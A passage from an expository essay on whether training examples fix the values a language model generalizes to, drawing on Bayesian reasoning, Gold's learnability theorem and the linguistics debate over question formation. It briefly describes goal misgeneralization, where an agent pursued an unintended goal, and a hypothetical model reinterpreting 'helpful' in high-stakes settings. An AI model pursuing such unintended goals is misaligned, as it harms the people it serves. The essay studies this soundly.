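# Do demonstrations and feedback determine the values an AI model generalizes to?

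## What does it mean for training data to leave a model's values open?

A large language model is a neural network that learns from a very large body of examples to produce text and, more recently, to operate software. Developers also want the model to be honest, look after its users' interests and refuse to help with serious harm. They train for these qualities much as they train for everything else, by showing the model examples of good behavior or scoring what it does. A finite set of examples can't cover the practically unlimited range of situations that come up once the public has the model, many of them unlike anything in the training data. The model's behavior in those situations depends on which general pattern it learned from the examples, and the examples may fit more than one.

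In *Alignment via Generalization*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) treat alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people actually want, as a question of whether a system that meets the requirements in its training will also meet ones it has never encountered. They list the conditions under which it will as an open problem. Linguists have long asked a similar question about children, who hear finitely many sentences but learn a language with infinitely many. A 1967 theorem by E. Mark Gold seemed to show that examples alone are not enough to learn such a language. In both fields, data underdetermine the answer when they fit two or more hypotheses that disagree about unseen cases. Inductive bias is whatever makes a learner prefer one hypothesis over another that fits its data equally well.

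### The stages of training

A modern model is trained in several stages, each starting from the network the previous stage produced. The K2 Team's *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on six open models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, documents the process in unusual detail. The first stage, pretraining, uses most of the computing power and supplies most of the model's knowledge. The network learns to predict the next token, a word or a piece of one, in ordinary text. The largest K2-Horizon model trained on 15.1 trillion tokens of web pages, code, mathematics, scientific literature and multilingual text in this stage.

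Midtraining continues pretraining's prediction task on a smaller and more carefully chosen set of documents. The K2 Team used about 1.9 trillion tokens, with more long documents, reasoning, code and instruction following than in pretraining. The term has no standard definition, and *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) applies it to any phase between pretraining and the much narrower training at the end.

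After that, the developer trains the model on conversations and tasks instead of general text. One method uses demonstrations, which are good responses for the model to imitate. Another uses preference feedback, in which people or other AI models pick the better of two responses. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the standard order. The language model first trains on demonstrations, then a reward model learns from the comparisons to score responses, and finally reinforcement learning adjusts the language model toward responses with high scores. Direct preference optimization, a popular shortcut, skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the comparisons. Reinforcement learning doesn't need preferences if a program can check the outcome, such as whether code runs.

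In practice, training can depart from the textbook sequence. For its largest model, the K2 Team first ran reinforcement learning on five separate copies of the network (one each for search, knowledge work, tool use, scientific reasoning, and following instructions while knowing when to abstain). It then merged the copies and used demonstrations to fill the remaining gaps. It used preference pairs only for two of the smaller models, to stop them from getting stuck in repetitive loops. Very little of this training is about values, but other developers add stages that are. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) cites character training and Constitutional AI, in which a model gives feedback based on a written list of principles. Here, "alignment training" means any training on demonstrations, preferences or rewards that is meant to give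 a model the intended values, and "base model" means whatever model a given stage starts from.

### What counts as a value

Here, a value is a disposition that governs a model's choices across many situations, including ones absent from its training. A model can have values in this sense whether or not it is conscious or has feelings. A model that learned to write courteous replies to customers from courteous training transcripts values courtesy only if it is also courteous in settings unlike those transcripts.

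Researchers define a model's values differently. *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour* (2026) defines them as behavioral traits that a model can express in the text it generates, to avoid presuming that the model has agency or coherent preferences about the world. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, require a stable preference structure that shows in a model's subjective judgments across diverse contexts. Stability is hard to establish, since GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 gave inconsistent answers on more than half of the items when they were asked five times, with randomness set low, to guess the emoji that belonged to a tweet. But that task involves little value judgment. When Zhang and colleagues put 150,000 survey-style queries to each of 106 models, the leading models' answers also varied, but around positions that persisted from prompt to prompt.

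Brown and Young studied choices rather than survey answers, in a toy setting. They trained small agents to reach one particular object in a maze, such as a red cross, and then put them in mazes with two objects. Training had not determined which of the two an agent should choose. Brown and Young gave each object a score based on three quarters of the pairings. The scores correctly predicted the more frequent choice in about 90 percent of the remaining pairings. So a learner can have orderly preferences in cases its training didn't cover, which raises the question of where that order comes from.

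### Two rules, one set of conversations

Suppose an assistant's alignment training consists of conversations in which people ask for help and get it. One person wants a cover letter polished, another wants a mortgage term explained, and a third has a bug in a spreadsheet. The demonstrator always does what the user asks, and this is always good for the user. The data therefore fit two rules, "do what the user asks" and "do what is good for the user". This is an ambiguous training set because it leaves open which rule the model will follow when the two conflict.

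Bayes' rule makes the difficulty exact. Write D for the training conversations, and "asks" and "good" for the two rules. In its odds form the rule reads:

$$\frac{P(\text{asks}\mid D)}{P(\text{good}\mid D)}=\frac{P(D\mid\text{asks})}{P(D\mid\text{good})}\times\frac{P(\text{asks})}{P(\text{good})}$$

The left side gives the posterior odds, which compare the two rules after the data are in. The last fraction is the prior odds, which compare them beforehand; a prior is inductive bias expressed as probabilities. The middle fraction, the likelihood ratio, measures how much more probable the data are under one rule than under the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* stresses that the evidence affects the calculation only through this ratio. When the examples are independent, each contributes its own ratio and the ratios multiply.

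Suppose the learner starts out favoring "asks" by 4 to 1. Both rules predict the cover letter, mortgage and spreadsheet conversations equally well, so each conversation multiplies the odds by 1. After ten thousand such conversations, or ten million, the posterior odds are still 4 to 1, an 80 percent chance of "asks". More careful demonstrators would not change the odds either, because the demonstrations contain no mistakes.

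Underdetermination in the strict sense requires rules that make the same predictions with the same confidence. Two rules can both be free of violations and still not predict the data equally well. Suppose that in each conversation "good" had allowed two equally likely replies and "asks" had allowed only one of them, and that the demonstrator gave that one every time. Each conversation would then double the odds in favor of "asks", and ten conversations would multiply the odds by 1,024.

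A single conversation can shift the odds substantially if "good" and "asks" predict different responses. Suppose a man who has barred himself from betting sites asks how to get around the block, and the demonstrator declines and talks with him about support instead. If this response has a probability of 0.95 under "good" and 0.05 under "asks", the likelihood ratio is 0.05/0.95, or 1/19. The odds for "asks" fall from 4 to 1 down to 4 to 19, and its probability drops from 80 percent to about 17 percent. A second such conversation lowers it to about 1 percent. If the learner had begun with odds of 1,000 to 1 for "asks", it would have taken three such conversations to make "good" more probable, which is still very few compared with the ten million that left the odds unchanged.

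The numbers are invented, and a neural network does not perform this calculation. Training adjusts millions or billions of weights to reduce error, and the resulting model may follow some blend of the two rules, or one rule in some contexts and the other in others. The prior represents a bias that nobody can read off directly. The calculation also covers only the rules somebody has thought to list, a limit that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out for any comparison of this sort. For example, it leaves out "Do what the user asks, except about gambling", which also predicts every conversation so far, including the man's.

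### Three claims that need separating

A rule like that can always be patched to fit the data, and people sometimes conclude that training on examples can never guarantee anything. This conclusion combines three separate claims: that some rival hypothesis always fits the data, that real learners end up with different hypotheses, and that these hypotheses disagree where the stakes are high.

As a matter of logic, some rival generalization always fits the same data. The philosopher Nelson Goodman gave this point its best-known form in the 1950s. Every emerald that anyone has examined so far is green. Suppose a thing counts as "grue" if it is examined before some future time t and is green, or if it is not examined before t and is blue. Every emerald examined so far is then also grue, so the same observations support both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue", which predict different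 colors for the first emerald dug up after t. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* explains why "grue" can't be ruled out just because its definition mentions a date. In a language that starts from "grue" and its mirror image "bleen", the definition of "green" has to mention a date too. Goodman's own answer was that people prefer "green" because they have a long record of making predictions with it, so their inductive bias comes from past use.

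This point holds for any finite data, so no experiment could overturn it, and it tells us little about AI in particular. Infinitely many curves pass through any finite set of points, yet people fit curves and make good predictions with them. If the existence of rival generalizations were enough to make alignment training fail, a network could not learn to recognize cats either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* recounts a similar complaint by Larry Laudan, that other philosophers of science defended weak versions of underdetermination but drew their dramatic conclusions from much stronger ones.

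Experiments show that neural networks do not always learn the rule a sensible person would have chosen from among those that fit the training data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an agent that learned to collect a coin which always sat in the same place. When researchers moved the coin, the agent went to the old place and ignored the coin. The reward was correct, but in training it fit two goals, collecting the coin and reaching that place. The report calls this goal misgeneralization and distinguishes it from goal misspecification, where the goal given to the system was an imperfect stand-in for the intended one.

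Even then, the rules that fit the training data might differ only on minor questions, such as whether a user would be better off with a shorter email. The concern is about much more consequential decisions, and *Broadening the training set for alignment*, an essay by a former neural-network researcher, explains it with an analogy to recognizing forks. A network that has seen forks with three, four and five tines will probably cope with a new one under slightly different lighting, but a two-tined wooden fork seen from below is much farther from its training. The essay compares most evaluations of AI models to the first case, and the hope that training a model as a chatbot will carry over to running the world to the second. One of its examples is an otherwise flawless model that at some point notices that humans are only a small share of the beings it could help or harm. Chat data would rarely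 have tested what "helpful" means in that situation. The essay also grants, with some hesitation, that Anthropic's Claude models have generalized ethical decisions remarkably well from chat and limited agent training. Finding out how far the remaining rules differ on high-stakes decisions again requires a disambiguating test, which uses cases where the rules give different answers.

### Which does most of the work?

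People who accept all this still argue over whether the data or the inductive bias matters more. That question has no definite meaning until someone says what varies. The table shows why, using the two-rule example. It gives the chance that a learner learns the rule "do what the user asks", for two learners with opposite inductive biases and three sets of data.

| Prior odds, "asks" to "good" | Ambiguous conversations only | One betting conversation added | Two added |
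|---|---|---|---|
| 4 to 1 | 80% | 17% | 1% |
| 1 to 4 | 20% | 1% | under 0.1% |

Down the first column, the data stays the same and the learner changes, so the whole difference between 80 and 20 percent comes from the bias. Along the top row, the learner stays the same, and two conversations produce an even larger difference. Both readings are correct. The result also depends on how much the learners differ. If their priors differed by a factor of a million, the gap between the rows would remain after many betting conversations.

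Experiments divide along the same lines, and a result of one kind cannot refute a result of the other. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) varies the data, training models to follow one value at a time and measuring what happens to the values left out. Other experiments hold the alignment data fixed and vary the base model. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) gave identical final training to models with different pretraining, and the models showed different priorities on unfamiliar moral dilemmas.

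Pretraining text can count as either data or part of the learner. It is data during pretraining, but whatever the network absorbs from it becomes part of the bias that the next stage inherits. Some of this lasts. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that internal directions for character traits form early in pretraining and can still steer the finished model. The order of training matters too. In Brown and Young's mazes, swapping the order of two training goals that shared a color or a shape could change an agent's final preferences considerably, even though the agent trained on the same two goals. So those 15 trillion tokens are part of the learner for a developer comparing two alignment methods on a finished base model, but data for a colleague still choosing what goes into the next pretraining run.

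## What did Gold's theorem prove about learning from examples?

The ten million ambiguous conversations in the earlier example did not change the odds between the two rules because the rules agreed on every one. E. Mark Gold studied a setting more favorable to the learner, in which every example that fits the target eventually appears. He proved that a learner can still fail in this setting, no matter how many examples it gets or what method it uses.

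### Languages, texts and guesses

Gold was interested in how children learn to speak, but his model includes little that is specific to children. His abstract, reproduced in the Language Evolution and Computation Bibliography, defines a language as a set of strings over a finite alphabet. The learner faces a class of possible languages, one of which is the target. It receives a text, which is an endless sequence of strings from the target language that includes each one at least once. The strings can come in any order and may repeat. A text contains only positive evidence, meaning strings that belong to the language.

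After each string, the learner guesses which language the strings come from and gets no feedback on whether the guess is right. It identifies the target in the limit if, after finitely many wrong guesses, it settles permanently on the correct language, even if it can't detect that it has done so. To learn the whole class, a learner must identify every language in the class from every text for that language. The learner can be any function from the strings so far to a guess, so it may have a perfect memory and unlimited computing power.

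### The proof

An alphabet with the single letter *a* is enough. Write $a^n$ for a string of $n$ *a*'s, and consider these languages:

$$L_n=\{a,\,aa,\,\dots,\,a^n\}\ \text{ for each } n,\qquad L_\infty=\{a,\,aa,\,aaa,\,\dots\}$$

Take any learner that identifies every $L_n$. The following text for $L_\infty$ defeats it.

1. Show the learner the string *a* again and again. An endless run of *a* is a text for $L_1$, so at some point the learner must guess $L_1$. Stop there.
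2. Now show it *aa* again and again. The strings so far, followed by an endless run of *aa*, make up a text for $L_2$, so at some point the learner must guess $L_2$. Stop again.
3. Go on to *aaa*, then to $a^4$, and so on, moving to the next string each time the learner has guessed the language that contains exactly the strings shown so far.
4. The resulting sequence contains every string of *a*'s, so it is a text for $L_\infty$. Yet the learner guesses $L_1$, later $L_2$, later $L_3$, and so on without end. It never settles on $L_\infty$.

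A learner could avoid the trap only if there were some $L_n$ that it never guessed during the matching run. That run would then continue forever, so the learner would fail on a text for $L_n$.

Adding languages to the class cannot help, since the learner still has to identify the original ones. The same proof works for any infinite language, with its strings in place of *a*, *aa*, *aaa* and so on. So no learner can identify a class that contains every finite language and at least one infinite language. Even the regular languages, the simple patterns that a machine with a fixed, finite memory can check, form such a class.

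A learner that always guesses the smallest language that fits the examples will identify every $L_n$, but on $L_\infty$ it keeps moving to larger guesses forever. A learner that always guesses $L_\infty$ fails if the target is $L_5$, because every string in $L_5$ also belongs to $L_\infty$, so no example can rule out that guess. A third learner could guess $L_\infty$ if a new longest string has appeared in the last 1,000 examples, and otherwise guess the smallest language that fits. It identifies every $L_n$, and it also identifies $L_\infty$ on many texts. But if a text for $L_\infty$ repeats old strings for 2,000 examples before each new longest one, this learner switches back and forth forever.

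The difficulty comes from the way the languages nest inside one another. In *Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science*, the philosopher Kent Johnson (2004) complains that well-known books have missed this. Any single language is learnable, since a learner that always guesses it will be right, so the complexity of individual grammars, which some of these books blame, isn't the cause. The number of languages isn't the cause either, since even with infinitely many, the first example identifies the right one if no two share a string.

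### Labeled examples and telltales

Gold also considered a richer source, which he called an informant. It presents every possible string and labels each one as inside or outside the language. The labels on strings outside the language are negative evidence, and they make a very simple method work.

The learner puts the candidate languages in a list and always guesses the first one that agrees with all the labels so far. The target has a finite position in the list. Each different language ahead of it disagrees with it about at least one string, and the informant will eventually present that string with its label. After finitely many steps, the labels have ruled out every wrong candidate ahead of the target, and the learner never moves past the target because it agrees with every label. For example, if the list begins with $L_\infty$ and the target is $L_5$, the label "not in the language"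 on $a^6$ rules out $L_\infty$. The method needs a list of candidates and a way to check whether each one contains a given string. A very large range of classes meets these requirements, including the context-sensitive languages, which are far richer than the regular ones.

With positive evidence alone, the same method gets stuck on any language that comes before the target and contains it. Putting smaller languages first would avoid this, but $L_\infty$ would then have to come after all the infinitely many $L_n$, so it would have no place in the list.

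The computer scientist Dana Angluin worked out in 1980 exactly which classes a learner can identify from positive evidence. By her condition, which Johnson gives in an appendix, every language $L$ in the class must have a finite subset $T$, now usually called a telltale, such that

$$\text{no language } L' \text{ in the class satisfies } T\subseteq L'\subsetneq L.$$

No language in the class that contains the whole telltale is a proper subset of $L$. Once the whole telltale has appeared in the examples, a learner can guess $L$ without the risk that the target is a smaller language contained in $L$.

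For $L_5$ the single string $a^5$ is a telltale, since every language in the class that contains it is at least as large as $L_5$. But $L_\infty$ has no telltale, because any finite set of its strings has a longest member, say $a^m$, and $L_m$ contains the whole set and is smaller than $L_\infty$. Whether a learner can succeed from the same examples depends on which other languages are in the class. Removing $L_\infty$ makes the class learnable again, and so does limiting the finite languages to $L_1$ through $L_{100}$, because $a^{101}$ is then a telltale for $L_\infty$.

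### The same structure in values

For example, suppose requests to an assistant have stakes of 1, 2, 3 and so on. The rule "comply when the stakes are at most *n*" corresponds to $L_n$, and "always comply" corresponds to $L_\infty$. Each demonstration shows the assistant rightly complying at some level of stakes.

If all the demonstrations show proper compliance, the cautious learner treats the highest stakes it has seen so far as the limit. If the developer meant "always comply", it will keep refusing requests at the next level up. The bold learner complies with everything. If the developer meant the limit to be 5, further demonstrations of proper compliance won't reveal the bold learner's mistake, but a single demonstrated refusal at stakes of 6 would.

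Actual alignment training includes refusals, and a preference comparison marks one of two responses as worse, so Gold's negative result doesn't directly show that alignment training can't work. The positive result for labeled examples doesn't guarantee that it will work either, because Gold's informant eventually labels everything, whereas a developer labels only a finite number of cases. A refusal at 6 implies a refusal at 7 only if the candidate rules are all thresholds. If "refuse at exactly 6" is also a candidate, the refusal at 6 doesn't settle what to do at 7.

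Even if a class meets Angluin's condition, there may be no fixed number of examples that guarantees a correct guess. *Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) gives a class of just two languages, all strings and all strings of even length. A learner can identify either one by guessing "even" until a string of odd length appears, then switching to "all strings". But the first odd-length string can appear arbitrarily late in the text. A developer who knew that the intended values were identifiable in the limit still wouldn't know whether the model had seen enough examples.

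### Does the theorem show that learners need built-in knowledge?

Many cognitive scientists have taken Gold's theorem as support for innate knowledge of grammar. Johnson reconstructs their argument roughly as follows. If nothing limited the languages a child could consider, the child would need negative evidence. Children learn without negative evidence, so there must be constraints, and these must be innate.

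This is partly right. The theorem covers every learner, including those with strong inductive biases, so a preference for simple or general hypotheses doesn't get around it. Each bias lets a learner succeed on some languages but makes it fail on others, as the cautious and bold learners show. A learner that succeeds must therefore be dealing with a narrower class of targets. But innateness, as Johnson puts it, is "nowhere modeled" in the theorem. The restriction on hypotheses could come from genes, earlier learning or, in a language model, pretraining.

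Johnson's more damaging objection is that the argument uses "learnable" in two senses. In Gold's sense, a learner must succeed on every text, however bizarre, but has no time limit. In the everyday sense, a normal child in a normal environment learns something close enough to the local language within a few years. Johnson cites an estimate that this takes about 4.3 million sentences. Neither sense implies the other. Children plainly learn language in the everyday sense, but nobody has shown that they could do it on every text Gold allows. Johnson compares this with Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which implies that no calculator can compute every truth of arithmetic but doesn't stop ordinary calculators from working. What children actually hear and how they use it are empirical questions that Gold's theorem doesn't answer.

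The same objection applies to drawing quick conclusions about AI from Gold's theorem. The texts that defeat a learner are built for that particular learner, with each new string withheld until the learner has settled on a guess. The people who produce training data aren't choosing examples to defeat the model.

### When absence counts as evidence

The compromise learner, which waited 1,000 examples for a new longest string, treated the absence of longer strings as evidence that the language had none. It failed only because a text could be arranged to mislead it. This kind of reasoning becomes sound if the examples are drawn at random.

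In his doctoral thesis on inferring context-free grammars, *A Study of Grammatical Inference*, James Horning (1969) accepts that a finite sample never singles out one grammar. He instead seeks a method that becomes more and more likely to settle on the right one. He gives each grammar a prior probability, uses grammars that assign probabilities to sentences, and compares them by Bayes' rule. His method also requires sentences to be drawn independently from a single fixed distribution. Chater and Vitányi (2007), in *'Ideal learning' of natural language*, call this assumption "clearly too restrictive" because in real speech and writing one sentence depends heavily on the last.

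The rules about stakes illustrate the effect of sampling. Suppose that one demonstration in ten would have stakes above 5 under "always comply", that none would under "comply when the stakes are at most 5", and that both rules predict the same mix of cases at 5 or lower. The chance that 100 independent demonstrations all have stakes of 5 or lower is $0.9^{100}$, or about 1 in 38,000, under the first rule and 1 under the second. Seeing 100 such demonstrations therefore shifts the odds by a factor of about 38,000 toward the rule with the limit, even though none of them is a refusal.

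But missing cases count as evidence only to the extent that they would otherwise have turned up. If only one demonstration in a million would have had stakes above 5, even a million demonstrations without one shift the odds by a factor of just 2.7. And if the developer never collected high-stakes cases, perhaps because they are expensive to write, their absence doesn't change the odds.

Chater and Vitányi prove a much more general result without assuming independence. They assume only that some computable process, fed with random coin flips, produces the text. Their ideal learner considers every program that could have produced it and gives a program of $p$ bits the weight $2^{-p}$, so that simple explanations count most. It then predicts the next word by a weighted vote. Write $\mu$ for the true distribution, $\lambda$ for the learner's, and $K(\mu)$ for the length in bits of the shortest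 program that generates $\mu$. That program is itself one of the voters, so for every text $x$

$$\lambda(x)\ \ge\ 2^{-K(\mu)}\,\mu(x).$$

However long the text gets, the learner's probability for it is never less than the true probability divided by the fixed factor $2^{K(\mu)}$. This limits how much probability the learner can give to words that the language does not allow, because doing so leaves less for the words that can come and, on average, puts its probability for the text further below the true one. Chater and Vitányi show that the expected probability given to ungrammatical words, summed over an endless text, is at most $K(\mu)/\ln 2$. If the shortest program were a million bits long, the expected average over the first billion words would be below 0.15 percent per word.

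The learner gives up a grammar that allows any string of words, even though no sentence ever contradicts it. Such a grammar is simple, but it is bad at predicting what people say.

These results assume error-free text and unlimited data, and they rely on a calculation that computers can only approximate. They also use a weaker definition of success than Gold's, under which the learner and its teachers may disagree about infinitely many sentences, as long as hardly anyone would ever say them. Chater and Vitányi describe the learner's choice of programming language as an inductive bias that enough data will overcome, but the data overcome it only for the kinds of cases they contain.

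This tradeoff is sensible for grammar, where it does no harm if two speakers disagree about a sentence ten billion words long. With values, a disagreement that almost never comes up can be the one that matters most. The essay gives the example of a flawless model that one day notices how few of the beings it could affect are human. Under the theorem, a learner can predict its training conversations almost perfectly and still be wrong about that case.

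### Valid output without the right rule

Kleinberg and Mullainathan keep Gold's arbitrary texts but change the learner's task. The learner has to produce a new string at each step rather than name the language, and from some point on all of its strings must belong to the target. They prove that this is possible for every countable list of languages, provided each language is infinite, since a finite one would run out of new strings.

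Their first example uses sequences of evenly spaced whole numbers, some with a lowest member and some continuing forever in both directions. No learner can identify these from examples, because after seeing members down to −50, it can't tell whether the sequence stops there. But a learner that has seen 4 and 7 can safely produce 10, 13, 16 and so on, because every candidate that contains 4 and 7 also contains those numbers.

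Often the candidates that fit have no new string in common, so the learner has to risk producing a string outside the target. At step *t*, the general method looks at the first *t* languages in the list. It keeps each one that fits the examples and lies inside every earlier one that fits, then produces a new string from the last language it kept. If a language earlier in the list than the target doesn't contain all of the target, a string it lacks will eventually appear in the text and rule it out. Once all such languages are ruled out, the target lies inside every earlier language that still fits, so the method keeps it. Any language it keeps after the target lies inside the target, so the new strings are valid even though the learner never identifies the target.

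The learner loses breadth. The last language on the list of survivors may be a small part of the target, and it may keep shrinking. Before the method has ruled out enough languages, it produces invalid strings, which Kleinberg and Mullainathan compare to hallucination in language models. Later it may produce only a small share of the valid ones, which they compare to mode collapse, a generative model's tendency to repeat a few kinds of output. They left open whether every method must trade breadth for validity. *On the Limits of Language Generation*, a paper from the same year, takes up the question, and *Generation through the lens of learning theory* (2024) credits follow-up work with resolving it for a large family of language models.

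In the strictest sense, full breadth means that a learner's range of possible outputs eventually matches the target language exactly and stays that way. One could then determine the language from that range, so the learner would have identified it. Full breadth is therefore impossible for any class of languages that learners can't identify, including those covered by Gold's theorem. With labeled examples this obstacle disappears, because the learner can find the language by enumeration.

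The rules about stakes fit this setting if each level of stakes contains infinitely many different requests. A learner that has seen compliance at level 3 can comply with any new request at level 3 or below and be right under every rule consistent with the examples so far. It never has to find out whether there is a limit. But if the true rule is "always comply", the learner will at every point be refusing some requests that it should accept.

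This weakens the pessimistic reading of Gold, because a model could act acceptably without having learned the intended rule. Charikar and Pabbaraju (2024) explain in *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit* that for a finite list of rules, a fixed number of distinct examples is enough for this. That number depends only on the list, not on which rule is the target or the order of the examples. An infinite list carries no such guarantee. Two distinct examples are enough for the evenly spaced numbers, but on some infinite lists the learner can never tell whether it has stopped making mistakes. It also follows that a long record of acceptable behavior is weak evidence that a model has learned the rule its developer intended.

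The generating learner can output any valid string, a freedom that an assistant mostly lacks. Kleinberg and Mullainathan extend their result to prompts that the learner must complete, but only when a good completion exists. When rules specify what is permitted, a learner unsure which one was meant can choose an action that all of them permit, if there is one. But when the man who has barred himself from betting sites asks how to get around the block, "do what the user asks" requires an answer and "do what is good for the user" requires declining. No response satisfies both, so the model's choice has to come from evidence about which rule was meant, or from its bias.

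## Did language learning turn out to need built-in grammar?

Linguists have argued for half a century over whether evidence or bias leads English-speaking children to the right rule for turning a statement into a yes/no question.

English speakers turn "The man is happy" into "Is the man happy?" by moving the auxiliary, a helping verb such as "is", "can" or "has", to the front. A child could learn this as "move the first auxiliary" or as "move the main-clause auxiliary". The two rules give the same question for every statement with only one auxiliary, but different questions for "The man who is tall is happy". Moving the first auxiliary produces the ungrammatical "Is the man who tall is happy?", while moving the main-clause auxiliary produces "Is the man who is tall happy?" Linguists call the first rule linear because it depends only on word order. They call the second hierarchical because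 it depends on how words group into phrases. To apply it, the speaker has to treat "the man who is tall" as a single unit.

### The poverty-of-the-stimulus argument

Noam Chomsky, who founded generative linguistics, has used this example since the 1960s to argue that children know more about grammar than their experience could have taught them. His argument from the poverty of the stimulus is roughly as follows.

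1. Children end up with the hierarchical rule and don't try the linear one along the way.
2. The sentences they hear hardly ever distinguish between the two rules.
3. Given such sentences, a learner with no bias toward hierarchical rules would often settle on the linear one, which looks simpler.
4. Children therefore have a bias toward hierarchical rules.
5. This bias is innate and specific to language.

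The last claim needs its own support, because the bias could also come from a general preference for simple explanations or from what a child has already learned about other sentences. Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026) state the argument more generally in *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*. A learner faces many hypotheses, gets input too sparse to eliminate most of them, and still reliably arrives at the right one. Unlike Gold's theorem, this argument is about actual children and what they hear, so researchers can test it.

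### Do children ever try the linear rule?

Crain and Nakayama (1987), in *Structure Dependence in Grammar Formation*, tested 30 children aged three to five. One experimenter worked a doll of Jabba the Hutt, from *Star Wars*, while the other gave the child instructions such as "Ask Jabba if the boy who is watching Mickey Mouse is happy". Each child got six sentences for which the two rules produce different questions.

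Of the 168 questions the children produced, 67 were ungrammatical, and the younger half got 62 percent wrong. But none of the children said anything like "Is the boy who watching Mickey Mouse is happy?", which the linear rule would produce. In 39 of the errors, the child put an extra auxiliary at the front and left the other two in place, as in "Is the boy who is being kissed by his mother is happy?" In another 15, the child started again halfway through, as in "Is the boy that is watching Mickey Mouse, is he happy?"

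The errors with an extra auxiliary are difficult to interpret. Nearly all the test sentences contained "is" twice, so the child's question doesn't show which "is" the child copied. After a second experiment on these errors, Crain and Nakayama concluded that children never entertain the linear rule, which was probably too strong. In *How poor is the stimulus?*, Yedetore, Linzen and colleagues (2023) cite a later experiment, from Ambridge, Rowland and Pine's *Is structure dependence an innate constraint?* (2008), as evidence that children occasionally make errors consistent with the linear rule. They still describe children as reliably favoring the hierarchical rule.

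A different rule could also have produced the children's questions. The psychologist Steven Pinker pointed out to Crain and Nakayama that relative clauses such as "who is tall" often contain information the listener already has. A child who avoided moving words out of such clauses would ask the same questions as one who knew which clause was the main one. Crain and Nakayama granted that their data couldn't rule this out, but suggested that the sentence "Every boy who is tall is taught to play basketball" might, because it doesn't presuppose any particular boys. They guessed that young children would turn that sentence into a question correctly too, but they hadn't tested it.

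### How often do children hear the deciding questions?

Chomsky had claimed that a person might go through much or all of life without hearing a question that distinguishes the two rules. Pullum and Scholz (2002) found such questions in every collection of text they searched. In a *Wall Street Journal* archive, the 180th question was "Is what I'm doing in the shareholders' best interest?" The linear rule would have produced "Am what I doing is in the shareholders' best interest?" They estimated that at least 1 percent of the questions in a typical collection distinguish the two rules.

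From this, Pullum and Scholz estimated how many deciding questions a child might hear. A study of American families had suggested that even a child in a household on welfare, the group with the least exposure to speech, hears about 10 million words by the age of three. At four words per utterance, that is 2.5 million utterances. If 30 percent of these are questions and 1 percent of the questions are deciding ones, the child hears about 7,500. They wrote that even if this estimate were ten times too high, the child would hear 750, and that anyone who thought this too few should say how many are needed.

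They also noticed that Chomsky's claim undermined itself, because if the questions that reveal which rule a speaker learned hardly ever come up, some adults might have learned the linear rule without anyone finding out.

Legate and Yang (2002), in *Empirical re-assessment of stimulus poverty arguments*, replied with more careful counts. Pullum and Scholz had taken some examples from a recorded session with a two-year-old named Nina, and that session had the most deciding questions of her 56. Across all the sessions, adults spoke 46,499 sentences to Nina, and only 14 were deciding questions. For a boy named Adam, the count was 4 out of 20,372. All 18 were questions with words like "where" and "what", such as "Where's the other dolly that was in here?", and none were the classic yes/no type.

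To judge whether this was enough, Legate and Yang looked at something else children learn at about the same age. English-speaking children often leave out the subject of a sentence until they are about three. According to a common account, they learn that English requires a subject from sentences like "There is a cat", where "there" fills the position without referring to anything. Such sentences made up 1.2 percent of a sample of adult speech to children. Dutch and German children also master where to put the verb at around three, and the sentences that teach them this had about the same frequency. Legate and Yang reasoned that if children learned the question rule from examples at that age, the deciding questions should be about as common.

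They are much rarer. Legate and Yang give Nina's figure as 0.068 percent of questions, but the 1.2 percent standard is a share of all sentences. As a share of all sentences, Nina's figure is 0.03 percent, a fortieth of the standard. At that rate, 2.5 million utterances would still include about 750 deciding questions, the number Pullum and Scholz had thought might be enough. So once the counts are comparable, the two sides disagree mainly about whether several hundred examples are enough.

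Legate and Yang's standard depends on the assumption that children learn each point of grammar from sentences that directly settle it. But children might also learn the question rule from evidence about other constructions. Pullum and Scholz make this argument about strings of auxiliaries such as "may have been writing". A child who knows which verb forms can follow "may", "have" and "been" can put the whole string together without ever hearing it.

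Even 7,500 examples would not rule out every wrong rule. "Is the man who is tall happy?" is evidence against "move the first auxiliary", but it fits "move any auxiliary". As with Gold's nested languages, no correct sentence can contradict the broader rule. Pullum and Scholz credit this point to the linguist Robert Freidin and set it aside. Legate and Yang add that the child would have to rule out endless other hypotheses, such as moving the auxiliary whose position in the sentence is a prime number. Children therefore need some bias to dismiss rules like these, and the dispute is over what kind of bias they have.

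### Learning from other sentences

In 2005, Florencia Reali and Morten Christiansen argued that simple statistics could provide the missing evidence. They used speech to children to train a model that counted only how often one word followed another. Given correct and incorrect versions of the deciding questions, the model usually chose the correct one. The incorrect question "Is the man who tall is happy?" contains the pair "who tall", which people almost never say, while the correct version contains the common pair "who is".

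Xuân-Nga Cao Kam and colleagues (2008) then found that this success rested on a coincidence of English vocabulary. "Who is" is common partly because people ask things like "Who is that?", where "who" doesn't introduce a relative clause. The model did poorly on related questions that lacked such helpful word pairs. It had passed a test that distinguishes between two rules without having learned either one. Yang and colleagues likewise describe the success of these early statistical learners as surface-level.

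Amy Perfors, Joshua Tenenbaum and Terry Regier (2011) took a more ambitious approach. They compared whole grammars, some hierarchical and some not, by how well each accounted for a sample of the speech that one child heard. Like Horning and like Chater and Vitányi, they used Bayes' rule with a prior that favors short descriptions. If a grammar $G$ takes $L(G)$ bits to write down, its prior probability is proportional to $2^{-L(G)}$, and for a sample of speech $D$ the best grammar is the one with the smallest value of

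$$L(G)-\log_2 P(D\mid G).$$

The second term is the number of bits needed to encode the sample with the grammar's help. A grammar that lists every sentence pattern in the sample encodes it in few bits but is very long, while one that allows any words in any order is short but predicts badly. The best grammar lies between these extremes.

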